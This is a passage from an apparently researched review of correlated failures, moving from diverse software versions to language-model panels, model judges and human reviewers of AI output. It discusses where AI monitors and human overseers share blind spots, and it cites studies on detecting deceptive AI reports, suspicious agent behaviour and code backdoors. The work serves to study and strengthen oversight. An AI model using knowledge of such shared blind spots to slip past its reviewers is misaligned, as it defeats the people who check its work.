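Two programs from A would fail together on 251 inputs in a million, and replacing one of them with a program from B would prevent most of those joint failures. Little of that gain comes from the negative covariance. If B's difficulty were exactly 0.0059 on every input, the covariance would be zero and the pair would still fail together on only 35 in a million. To match independence, a second checker only has to do no worse where the first is weak than it does elsewhere.

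Experiments have rarely found negative covariance. Littlewood and colleagues report that the difficulties for the two universities in the 1986 experiment were positively correlated. An experiment with deliberately planted errors produced a negative correlation, but they call it rather contrived. They see no way at present to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

Forced diversity means requiring teams to work differently, for instance with different programming languages or testing methods, instead of only keeping them apart. Airbus did this for the A320's flight-control software. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements.

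The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives an argument for forcing diversity when nobody knows which process is better. It implies that the joint failure rate of a mixed pair can't exceed the geometric mean of the joint failure rates for a pair of A programs and a pair of B programs, so a mixed pair is never worse than the worse of the two same-process pairs. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, likewise conclude that forced diversity limits the worst case when developers can't predict how reliable each method will be. A mixed pair can still be worse than the better same-process pair. If B's programs fail often enough on the inputs that are hard for A's programs, a second A program would be a better partner for an A program than a B program would, even though B's own worst inputs are different.

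Littlewood and Miller also worked out how to divide several programs among the available processes for a system that fails only if every program fails. With five programs and three equally good processes, splitting them two, two and one is better than three, one and one. But the theorems depend on assumptions, and Feldt (1998) notes in *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions* that Littlewood and Miller warned these might not hold in practice.

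For a majority vote of three programs, they found no simple rule of this kind. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of hard input. Programs from processes A and B always fail on the first, those from B and C on the second, and those from A and C on the third. Each program fails on two of the three kinds, but a vote of one program from each process fails on all three because two of the programs are always wrong, so a single program would be better. If the system needed only one of the three programs to be correct, it would never fail on these inputs.

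Experiments with forced diversity have also given mixed results. In *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'*, Popov, Stankovic and Strigini (2012) used a large population of programs to test various forced differences. Some combinations reduced failures much more than separate development alone. But the gains varied widely between combinations and tasks, and more diversity did not always bring a larger gain.

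### How the benefit changes as programs improve

Estimating a difficulty function requires many programs for the same task. Van der Meulen obtained them for his doctoral thesis, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008), from a programming-contest website run by Miguel Revilla at the University of Valladolid. The contributors came from all over the world, and most were aged 18 to 25.

The problem he studied most closely uses a simple procedure that halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Given two numbers, a program has to find the longest such sequence for any starting number between them. He collected 36,123 attempts by 13,575 authors and ran them on 2,500 pairs of numbers. The most common mistake was to assume that the first number of a pair would be the smaller, which was not in the specification. About a third of the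 first attempts he classified had this fault.

Van der Meulen then took only each author's first attempt and removed the least reliable programs step by step. At each step, he calculated how much less often both programs in a random pair would fail together than a single program would fail alone. While the pool was unreliable, this gain was close to what it would be if the programs failed independently. Once the average failure rate fell below about 0.5%, the gain levelled off at roughly 100-fold.

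He repeated the analysis on 60 other problems, with 89,402 programs in total. For programs that failed on 0.1% to 1% of inputs, the average gain was 68-fold, while independent failures would give a gain of 100-fold to 1,000-fold. For programs that failed on 0.01% to 0.1% of inputs, the average gain was 135-fold, while independent failures would give 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold.

If a pair of programs fails 100 times less often than one program, the second program fails on 1% of the inputs on which the first fails. If the programs failed independently, this conditional miss rate would keep falling as they improved. In van der Meulen's data, it mostly stopped falling at around 1%.

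The model may explain this pattern. If one kind of mistake causes all the failures and affects a share s of the inputs, the coincident-failure ratio is 1/s, however many programs contain the mistake. The assumption about which number comes first affects almost half of the inputs, so by itself it gives a ratio of only about 2. As van der Meulen removed the worst programs, other mistakes, such as leaving the last number out of the range, became the main causes of failure. These affected fewer inputs, so the remaining failures were more concentrated.

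The gain from a second program varied widely between problems, and for one problem it disappeared. That problem asked for the last non-zero digit of a factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to a given number. The most reliable of the faulty programs all failed on the same input, 9375. The website's automatic judge accepted both 3 and 8 as the answer for 9375, so van der Meulen had to write his own program to find out which was right.

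He also measured the effect of using different languages. In the number-sequence problem, Pascal programmers who used the language's standard loop made far fewer loop mistakes than C programmers. Forced diversity is meant to exploit this kind of difference. Yet across the 60 problems, pairing a C program with a Pascal program increased the gain by only about 13% compared with pairs from randomly divided pools. The two languages led to some different mistakes, but most of the hard inputs were hard in both.

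The programs were short, mostly between a few dozen and a few hundred lines. Discarding bad programs also differs from a real development process, which improves programs by testing them. That testing may make the programs more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the difficulty model to programs under test and examines the trade-off between greater reliability and a possible loss of diversity.

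### Averages and particular pairs

The models describe the average result of repeating a development process many times, and a particular pair of programs can do much better or worse than that average. Two programs may happen to fail on completely different inputs, even if the process that produced them makes joint failures common. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing a coin twice and getting two heads, which doesn't show that the coin is biased.

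A finished program either fails on a given input or doesn't, so for two finished programs the probability θ(x) becomes 0 or 1. The joint failure rate is still the product of the two failure rates plus the covariance between the two records of failure. That covariance equals φσ₁σ₂, so this is the same as the earlier formula for φ. Littlewood and colleagues therefore use the models only as a guide to choosing processes.

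Applying an average from one project to another is also risky. Popov and colleagues paired each of the 1986 programs from Virginia with each one from Irvine. On average, these pairs failed together 30 times as often as independence predicts, but 64 times less often than a single program failed. (This 30 is higher than the ratio of almost 10 given earlier, which counts an input once however many programs fail on it.) For a new project whose programs are 100 times as reliable, keeping the factor of 30 predicts that a pair will fail together about once in a billion inputs, while keeping the factor of 64 predicts about once in ten million. Popov and colleagues know of no theory that justifies choosing either factor. Van der Meulen's levelling-off supports the more pessimistic prediction of once in ten million, at least for small programs.

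### An AI and its reviewer

Researchers have already extended these models beyond software, and the mathematics does not depend on what the two components are. For an AI system and a human reviewer, θA(x) can be the probability that the AI is wrong on case x, and θB(x) the probability that a reviewer picked from the available staff would get that case wrong working alone. The joint error rate is again the product of the averages plus the covariance. Dividing it by the AI's error rate gives the conditional miss rate:

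conditional miss rate = E[θAθB] / E[θA]

This is the reviewer's average difficulty, with extra weight on the cases where the AI is most likely to err. Suppose the AI has the difficulties of process A, so it errs on 0.1% of the easy cases and 5% of the hard ones. Three reviewers could each be wrong on 10% of all cases and still give very different protection:

| Reviewer's error rate on cases easy for the AI (90%) | Reviewer's error rate on cases hard for the AI (10%) | Reviewer's overall error rate | Share of the AI's errors missed |
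|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 6% | 46% | 10% | 40% |
| 11% | 1% | 10% | 2.5% |

A human reviewer is less likely to catch an AI's errors if the same cases are hard for both. Training them separately doesn't guarantee that they will find different cases hard. A doctor and an image-reading model learn in different ways, but a blurred scan hides a tumour from both, and a rare disease gives both few examples to learn from. A long column of figures, by contrast, may tire a person but be easy for a machine.

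Littlewood and colleagues make a similar point about safety systems with two channels that measure different physical quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Different sensors protect well against physical breakdowns, but the people who program the two channels may still find the same situations difficult.

Difficulty is easier to measure for an AI than it was for conventional software. Estimating θ(x) for a program required many separately written versions. If a language model's answers vary from run to run, its operator can run it repeatedly on the same case and count the errors. The operator can also give the case to several reviewers. The repeated runs measure the difficulty for that particular model, which is what its operator needs to know.

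The same measurement shows how much a second run of the model could help. If the model is wrong half the time on every case, two runs fail independently. If it is instead always wrong on half the cases and always right on the rest, its average error rate is the same, but the second run repeats every error of the first.

All of this assumes that the AI doesn't influence the reviewer's judgment of the case. With automation bias, the two can fail together on a given case more often than θA(x) × θB(x), and the conditional miss rate will be higher than the formula gives.

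## Whether different language models make different mistakes

The cheapest way to check a language model's output is with another language model. People who do this often pick a model from a different company, hoping that the inputs that are hard for the first model will be no harder than usual for the second. Researchers can test this much more easily than Knight and Leveson could, because hundreds of models have already answered the same public test questions.

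### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models, mostly through two public leaderboards. The one run by the company Hugging Face had 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the study counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong.

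On Helm, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random choices. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would by chance.

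φ measures only whether two models fail on the same questions, not whether they give the same wrong answer. That difference matters when a check works by comparing answers, because identical wrong answers look like confirmation. When both models in an average pair on Helm are wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, so comparing answers would expose only about 40% of their joint errors.

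However, two models with nothing in common could still choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict, because many questions have one wrong option that is more plausible than the others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this. Their figures show that models' mistakes coincide, but not that the models share a flaw.

### How models come to share errors

Some models share errors because one is built from the other. On Helm, two of Meta's Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong; one of them extends a text-only model to images. Across all pairs of models on Hugging Face, having the same developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, after allowing for accuracy and other features, and having the same architecture (the basic design of the network) raised it by another 7.6 points. On Helm, where many developers keep the architecture secret,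 having the same developer raised agreement by only 2.2 points.

A different company name doesn't guarantee a different model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. A buyer who paired them for diversity would have gained almost nothing. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

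Models with no common ancestor still learn from much of the same text. *RAL2M* (2026), a paper on automated customer service, names overlapping web text as a cause of dependence between models. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked models from four competing developers about the features of 300 writing systems and collected 12,000 answers. The models over- and underestimated the same features, by almost the same amounts. The paper attributes this to the web text that all four developers use. That is plausible, but the comparison can't separate the effect of web text from the effects of other things the models may share.

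One of those things is training on other models' outputs. According to the research that *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reviews, a model trained this way can inherit and amplify its teacher's biases, and repeated rounds of such training gradually remove unusual outputs. Using several teachers may not help much. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that leading models from different developers often give very similar answers even to open-ended questions, and warns developers not to overestimate the variety they get by combining them.

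Similar tuning and testing may also make models more alike. Developers use similar methods to train models to follow instructions, and they compare the models on many of the same public tests. Errors that those tests miss can remain in every model, just as Knight and Leveson thought ordinary testing left shared misconceptions in programs. None of these studies measured how large this effect is.

Models can also make the same mistakes because they read the same bad evidence. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models used retrieved documents to decide how betting questions had turned out. Each was right about 82% of the time. A majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time if their errors were independent, but it was right only 82.9% of the time. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong in 77%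 of cases, typically because the documents were ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. Giving one of the three models a different source of evidence might fix that, but adding a fourth model wouldn't.

### Better models, more similar mistakes

Kim and colleagues also found that when two models both get a question wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they are more accurate overall. On Helm, the rate of agreement was about 13.5 percentage points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average than for two average models, about six times the effect of having the same developer. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added only about 5 points, less than a shared developer or architecture did.

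Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. The measure, called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), therefore removes the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would have:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

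A language model gives each answer option a probability. To find the observed agreement on a question, Goel and colleagues multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. This is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. They then average over all questions. For the chance agreement, they assume that each model gives the right option its usual average probability, p₁ or p₂, and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong options. With m options per question:

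chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (m − 1)

Suppose two models always put all their probability on one option, and each is right on 80% of four-option questions. Their chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is 0.147/0.347, or 0.42. A CAPA of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would, and a negative value means they agree less often.

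Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy. Within each group, they compared each model only with models from other developers, so that one company's related models wouldn't inflate the result. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions, and an unusual architecture did not seem to be enough to avoid it.

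Both studies used multiple-choice tests and models that are now old. In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than weaker ones, so the trend may not hold for every kind of work.

Two models' errors can be more strongly correlated than another pair's and still coincide less often, if the models are more accurate. Suppose two models are each wrong on 40% of questions, and their errors have a correlation (φ) of 0.3. Both are wrong on 23% of questions, and the second is wrong on 58% of the questions the first gets wrong. If two better models are each wrong on 10% of questions, with a φ of 0.6, both are wrong on only 6.4%, although the second is now wrong on 64% of the questions the first gets wrong. The better pair is much safer overall, but its second model contributes less to that safety.

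### When one model grades another

Developers often use one model to judge other models' answers when they have no answer key. A judge that relies on its own knowledge will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues simulated this by marking models on Helm against the judge's answers instead of the correct ones. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company. They underrated more accurate models because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves.

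Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions, again without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Across all nine judges, the correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. Accurate models tend to resemble the judges, so some of the higher scores were deserved, but correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. Proving that similarity causes the higher scores would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do.

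Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, come closest to measuring what a second model adds as a checker. They had 37 models from seven families solve problems from nine benchmarks and judge whether solutions were correct. One of their measures is a checker's conditional miss rate, the share of wrong solutions it accepts. Models that were better at solving problems tended to accept a larger share of wrong solutions from themselves and their own family, but a slightly smaller share from other families.

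Lu and colleagues then compared the accuracy of the solutions a checker accepted with the accuracy of all the solver's solutions. Checkers from another family improved accuracy the most, and models checking themselves improved it the least. Models from the two strongest families already rechecked their work while solving, in 96% of outputs for one family and 73% for the other, which may be why another check added so little. The study covered only openly available models with up to 72 billion parameters, but it is good evidence for choosing a checker from another family, even if that checker's errors are far from independent of the solver's.

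### Questions that defeat every model

Several methods choose among the answers of a group of models. A router sends each question to the model most likely to answer it well, a vote takes the most common answer, and a cascade asks a cheap model first and turns to a stronger one if the cheap one seems unsure. All of them return an answer that some member gave, so the limit of 1 − β applies: when every member is wrong, there is no right answer to choose. Chen points out that the most such a method can gain over the best single model is therefore that model's error rate minus β. (A method that writes a new answer of its own can go beyond this limit.)

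Pairwise correlations can't reveal this limit, as the earlier example of three checkers showed, and they can't reveal how close a vote will come to it either. Here the checkers are models A, B and C, answering four equally common kinds of question:

| | Kind 1 | Kind 2 | Kind 3 | Kind 4 | Limit (1 − β) | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong models in group 1** | A, B, C | A | B | C | 75% | 75% |
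| **Wrong models in group 2** | none | A, B | A, C | B, C | 100% | 25% |

In both groups, φ is zero for every pair, yet the group with the higher limit has by far the worse majority vote.

The 17 problems that all 67 models in Chen's study failed came from MATH-500, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The models came from 21 providers and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Pairwise correlations predicted a β of 0.023, or about 8 problems, while the observed β was 0.052, or 17 problems. The excess is therefore only about nine problems.

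Chen explains the excess with a simple model. Suppose a share π of questions defeats every model, and each of m models fails independently on the rest at a rate a. Then:

β = π + (1 − π)aᵐ

If 5% of questions are impossible for every model (π) and each model independently gets 20% of the rest wrong (a), two models are both wrong on 8.8% of questions and five are all wrong on 5.03%. Adding more models can't bring the share of questions they all get wrong (β) below 5%. A standard statistical model fitted to pairwise correlations doesn't include impossible questions, so it predicts that β will keep falling towards zero. In Chen's data, this kind of prediction was accurate for pairs, but the actual rate for the full group was about 2.5 times the predicted one.

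The 17 problems may not all have been beyond the models. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) sampled 12 answers from Qwen3-235B to each of the 500 MATH-500 problems, and at least one was right on 98.6% of them. That leaves seven unsolved problems, so Qwen solved at least ten of Chen's 17. Chen's models also included a version of Qwen3-235B. Repeated attempts may explain some of the difference, but so may grading. Chen's best model scored only 83.6%, while the most common of Qwen's 12 answers was right on 95.2% of Liu's problems. A grader that rejects a correct answer because of its form could make every model appear to fail on the same problem, and ten such cases would account for the whole excess. Chen acknowledges that automatic grading is sensitive to how it extracts answers.

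To guard against faulty grading in a programming test, Chen kept only problems whose published solution passed. All 18 models failed 5 of the 63 problems, a β of 7.9%. This is better evidence that every model fails some of the same problems, but it rests on only five, an even smaller base than 17.

The format of a test also affects β. On 130 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, at least one of 52 models got each question right. Chen then removed the options and asked 18 models for written answers. On 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, a panel of five model judges found all 18 answers wrong. That count ranged from 3 to 19 depending on how many judges had to accept an answer. Part of the difference comes from using fewer models. But when there are only a few options, some model in a large group will also often be right by luck, so multiple-choice tests can hide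 questions that no model can answer.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Several researchers have used a formula from survey statistics to express the overlap between judges as a number of independent votes. If k judges have equally variable errors, and each pair has an error correlation of φ, the variance of their average error is (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k times that of one judge. For n independent judges, it would be 1/n times that of one judge. Setting the two equal gives:

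n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average φ would raise this to at most 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes.

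Agreement among these nine judges was much weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges would have been. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, while independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The label counted as correct was the most common choice among 100 people, who disagreed about many of the items, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges' votes were only as informative as 2.7 independent votes.

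Choosing judges from different families hardly helped. The average φ was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average φ to 0.46. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found a related effect within single models. In all ten comparisons, switching on a model's reasoning mode made two of its wrong samples more likely to give the same answer.

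Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges on the same three collections of items that Kohli used and found that together they were worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes. The number depends on the panel's purpose. When the aim was to reproduce the spread of human opinion rather than find one correct label, the panel's error matched that of 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels.

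A panel can be useful even if it is worth only a few independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, used 21 judges made by combining models with different prompts. The average φ was 0.36, so the judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed each of them. Model family made a bigger difference in this study, where φ was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them.

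### Mixed panels and the best single model

A common alternative to a mixed panel is self-consistency, which means asking one model repeatedly and taking its most common answer. Chen compared the two methods using six models of similar accuracy. The error correlation was 0.80 between repeated answers from the best model and 0.42 between answers from different models. With three answers each, the mixed panel was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. The gain ranged from 1 to 5 points across 60 random splits of the data. On MATH-500, the gain was 2 points and not statistically significant.

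Liu found larger gains. Liu compared two ways of choosing from a fixed set of 12 Qwen answers to each of 674 olympiad problems. Qwen's most common answer was right on 65.4% of the problems, and the answer favored by a panel of four models from different companies was right on 72.6%. Some of this gain may have come from better models on the panel, but Liu reports that different errors still gave an advantage when the panel's members were equally accurate.

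It is harder for a group of models to beat its best member. Kohli's panel scored about the same as its best judge on one collection (72.0% against 71.8%), but lower on two others (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%). Chen tried all 455 groups of three from 15 models and found that majority voting was on average 2 points less accurate than the group's best member on easier questions and 10 points less accurate on hard ones. This usually happens because the models differ in quality, and two weaker models that share a mistake outvote a stronger one.

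These results are compatible, because a mixed panel can beat repeated answers from a comparable model and still lose to a better model. But as Kohli points out, finding the best model requires knowing the correct answers. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), four panels answering medical questions were more accurate than the average of 34 models and made fewer high-risk errors, but on average did slightly worse than their best members. A panel is therefore reasonable for someone who can't tell which model is best, but someone with a few hundred graded cases may do better to find the best model and use it alone.

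Graded cases can also improve the panel. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and one measure of diversity by 25% to 56%. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate but duplicated the others, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower in accuracy. The researchers chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new items.

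A panel can also flag cases for review instead of deciding them. If every disagreement goes to a person, the only mistakes that person won't see are those where all the models give the same wrong answer. Liu's four models did so on 0.4% of MATH-500 problems and 4% of olympiad problems, but on 14.3% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge with up to ten options per question.

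## Whether people and AI models make different mistakes

When every model on a panel gives the same wrong answer, only a checker with different weaknesses can catch it. A person seems a good choice because people and language models fail in some different ways. People get tired and overlook things, while language models invent facts and can change their answer when the same information is reordered. But language models learn largely from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up some of people's mistakes. Both may also get some questions wrong simply because the questions are hard.

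### People and models on eight oversight tasks

Shi and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far. They used questions from eight datasets, two models (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash), and raters recruited through Prolific, who worked in July and August 2026. Unless stated otherwise, the human answer is again the most common answer among three people working without help.

People and Sonnet were both wrong on the same question 1.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. With independent errors, people would have been right on 62.5% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, the same as on all the others, but they were right on only 36.7% of them. People could therefore correct Sonnet on 12.7% of all questions, about two-fifths fewer than the 21.7% that independent reviewers of the same accuracy could have corrected.

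A second model would have caught fewer of Sonnet's errors than people did. On the 3,163 questions that Shi and colleagues set aside for testing, people and Gemini were almost equally accurate (64.6% and 64.9%), but the published figures imply that people caught 37% of Sonnet's errors and Gemini only 24%. People caught more than Gemini on seven of the eight datasets. This difference reflects the lower error correlation between people and models reported earlier.

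The amount of protection varied widely. The last two columns of this table follow from the published accuracies on the test questions.

| Task | Questions | People right | Sonnet right | Sonnet's errors people caught | Coincident-failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should a household robot carry out this task? (SafeAgentBench) | 511 | 85% | 78% | 46% | 3.5 |
| Factual questions that need a web search (FACTS) | 240 | 80% | 81% | 53% | 2.4 |
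| Facts about different cultures (CulturalBench) | 1,227 | 71% | 73% | 40% | 2.1 |
| Is an AI's message deceptive? (Liars' Bench) | 371 | 47% | 47% | 28% | 1.4 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBEH-Safety) | 238 | 40% | 49% | 22% | 1.3 |
| Is an AI agent behaving suspiciously? (SHADE-Arena) | 106 | 61% | 69% | 52% | 1.2 |
| Which of two chatbot replies did the user prefer? (Attune) | 412 | 46% | 53% | 36% | 1.2 |
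| When should groups be treated differently? (Difference Awareness) | 58 | 38% | 84% | 44% | 0.9 |
| **All** | 3,163 | 65% | 67% | 37% | 1.8 |

The ratio is a poor guide to how much protection people gave. It was highest for the household robot tasks, yet people caught more of Sonnet's errors there than average. They were right on 85% of these tasks, so if their errors had been independent of Sonnet's they would have caught 85% of its errors instead of 46%. On the puzzles the ratio was only 1.3, but people caught just 22% of the errors because they were bad at puzzles. (The lowest ratio, 0.9, rests on only nine Sonnet errors.)

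Part of the overlap arises because some datasets were harder than others for both people and Sonnet, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. If errors had been independent across the whole pool of questions, the expected number of joint errors would have been 369, but the actual number was 661. Assuming independence only within each dataset raises the expected number to about 422, so differences between datasets explain just under a fifth of the excess. The rest comes from particular questions within a dataset.

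### Which errors people caught

On household tasks that specified the objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused two that people accepted. People were also too cautious, refusing 15 safe tasks that Sonnet correctly accepted, while Sonnet refused one that people correctly accepted. Human judgment was clearly useful where an unsafe action does much more harm than a needless refusal.

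In another task, Sonnet and people judged reports from an AI trading agent to its manager, taken from Liars' Bench. Sonnet called more of them deceptive than people did. It wrongly flagged 31 honest reports that people judged correctly, while people wrongly flagged two that Sonnet judged correctly. Sonnet also caught four deceptive reports that people missed, and people caught none that Sonnet missed. People would mostly have corrected Sonnet's false alarms here, which is useful but wouldn't have stopped any more deception.

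A human in the loop is usually one person, not three. Individual raters were right on about 59% of the test questions, and groups of three on 65%. Most of this difference comes from questions that Sonnet got right. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, the published figures imply that a single rater was right about 35% of the time and a group of three 37%. Voting helps little on questions that most people get wrong, so the two extra raters prevented many false alarms but caught few additional errors.

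### Help from a model, and choosing between answers

Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of AI assistance. In the first, described earlier, Gemini split a task into parts. In the second, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with a short reason for each, in random order and without indicating which was most likely.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| **Sonnet offers possible answers** | | |
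| People right on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| People right where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| **Gemini splits the task** | | |
| People right on all questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| People right where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With Sonnet's suggestions, people and Sonnet were both wrong on about 27.6% of questions, compared with 22.0% without them, so the number of Sonnet's errors that people missed would have risen by about a quarter. Overall accuracy changed little because people became more accurate on questions the models got right, by 7 percentage points with Sonnet's help and 12 with Gemini's. On detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, where a wrong approval matters most, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and to 84.9% with Gemini's.

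Offering alternatives did not solve the problem. When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but one of its other suggestions was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on Liars' Bench and 16% on Attune. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet favoured, so they weren't just following its ranking. (The next section looks at why seeing a model's answer has this effect.)

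Some of the drop may simply reflect poor suggestions, since the assistants could not search the web, while the models that took the factual and cultural tests could. Accuracy on the factual questions fell by 26 points with Sonnet's suggestions, and their quality could explain much of that. The uncertainty about random assignment mentioned earlier also weakens the evidence that assistance caused the drop, but it doesn't affect the comparison between models and people who worked without help.

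Another approach is to collect the person's and the AI's answers separately and choose between them. If someone could always pick the right answer when either Sonnet or the unassisted people had it, accuracy would be 78.0%, almost 13 points above Sonnet alone. That would be strong complementarity, where people and AI together do better than the better of the two alone. The selection methods that Shi and colleagues tested achieved almost none of this gain. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment method and human–model pairing, even the best selection rule for each combination, picked in hindsight, was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better source for everything.

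When people and a model disagree, it is hard to know which to believe. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For agreement among the human raters, the figure was 64%. One rule chose the answer from whichever side answered more consistently, and kept the model's answer in a tie. On 39 unsafe household tasks that people judged correctly, the rule kept Sonnet's wrong answer because all five of Sonnet's attempts agreed.

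Rules for choosing which questions to send to people may work better if they are tailored to the dataset. In CulturalBench, raters marked each of several answers as true or false, and most questions had exactly one true answer. When Sonnet marked more than one answer as true, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 96 questions, while Sonnet was right and people wrong on 23. When Sonnet marked exactly one, it was right and people wrong on 133 questions, while people were right and Sonnet wrong on 20. Sending people only the questions where Sonnet marked more than one answer as true would have corrected many more errors than it introduced. But Shi and colleagues found this pattern after seeing the results, so the rule needs to be tested on new questions.

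### How far these results apply

Shi and colleagues accepted a dataset only if a model scored below 70% on a sample of it. They rejected one test of spotting hidden backdoors in code because the model scored 95.8%. The results therefore don't measure how well people catch the rare errors of a model that is nearly always right. This selection rule also makes people look better by comparison, because there was no matching limit on their scores.

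The raters were paid $15 for a session meant to last an hour and were not specialists in the subjects they judged. An engineer who reviews code for a living might catch many more of a model's errors, but might also share more of the blind spots in the technical writing that models learn from. The data can't show which effect is larger. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were also not their developers' most capable models, and a stronger model's remaining errors may be harder for people to see.

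Mistakes in the answer key could make the overlap look larger than it is. The datasets had to have at least 90% correct labels, so up to 10% could be wrong. If the key was wrong on 5% of questions, and people and Sonnet both gave the true answer to them, those questions would account for 5 of the 22 percentage points of joint error. People and models may also have both failed Attune questions for lack of information, because the questions left out earlier parts of the conversation that the original user had seen.

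### Radiologists, doctors and AI

Breast screening offers a way to test whether trained specialists and AI make different mistakes. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, studied 729 cancers from Australia's screening programme. In every case, two radiologists had separately read the woman's previous scan as normal. Experienced radiologists reread those scans and judged that the first two had missed a visible cancer in about a quarter of the cases.

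Two AI models, GMIC and GLAM, were also about 1.6 times as likely to miss a cancer if two radiologists had already overlooked it. GMIC missed 17.0% of these cancers and 10.5% of the others, while GLAM missed 20.2% and 12.7%. The models also did worse when two specialists, who knew that every case contained a cancer, disagreed about where it was. GMIC missed 4.5% of cancers when the specialists marked almost exactly the same area, and 9.2% when their markings matched poorly.

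Jiang and colleagues' figures probably don't support their conclusion that AI could find more than 80% of the cancers that two radiologists overlook. The AI model, GMIC, also flagged about 89% of the cancers that reviewers could not see on the earlier scan even with hindsight, so it was almost certainly reading the later scans, on which radiologists had found the cancer. The comparison shows that the same cancers were harder for both radiologists and the AI, but not how many the AI would have caught on the earlier scans. The sample also contains only cancers that screening eventually found, which leaves out any that radiologists and AI would both have kept missing.

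Some evidence suggests that radiologists and AI have different weaknesses too. Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, examined 26 cancers on which a commercial AI system and a radiologist had disagreed. The 15 that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, and the 11 that a radiologist missed had a median size of 21 mm. The AI therefore found some large tumours that a radiologist had missed. But the sample is very small, and by design it excludes cancers that both missed, so it can't show how often their errors coincide.

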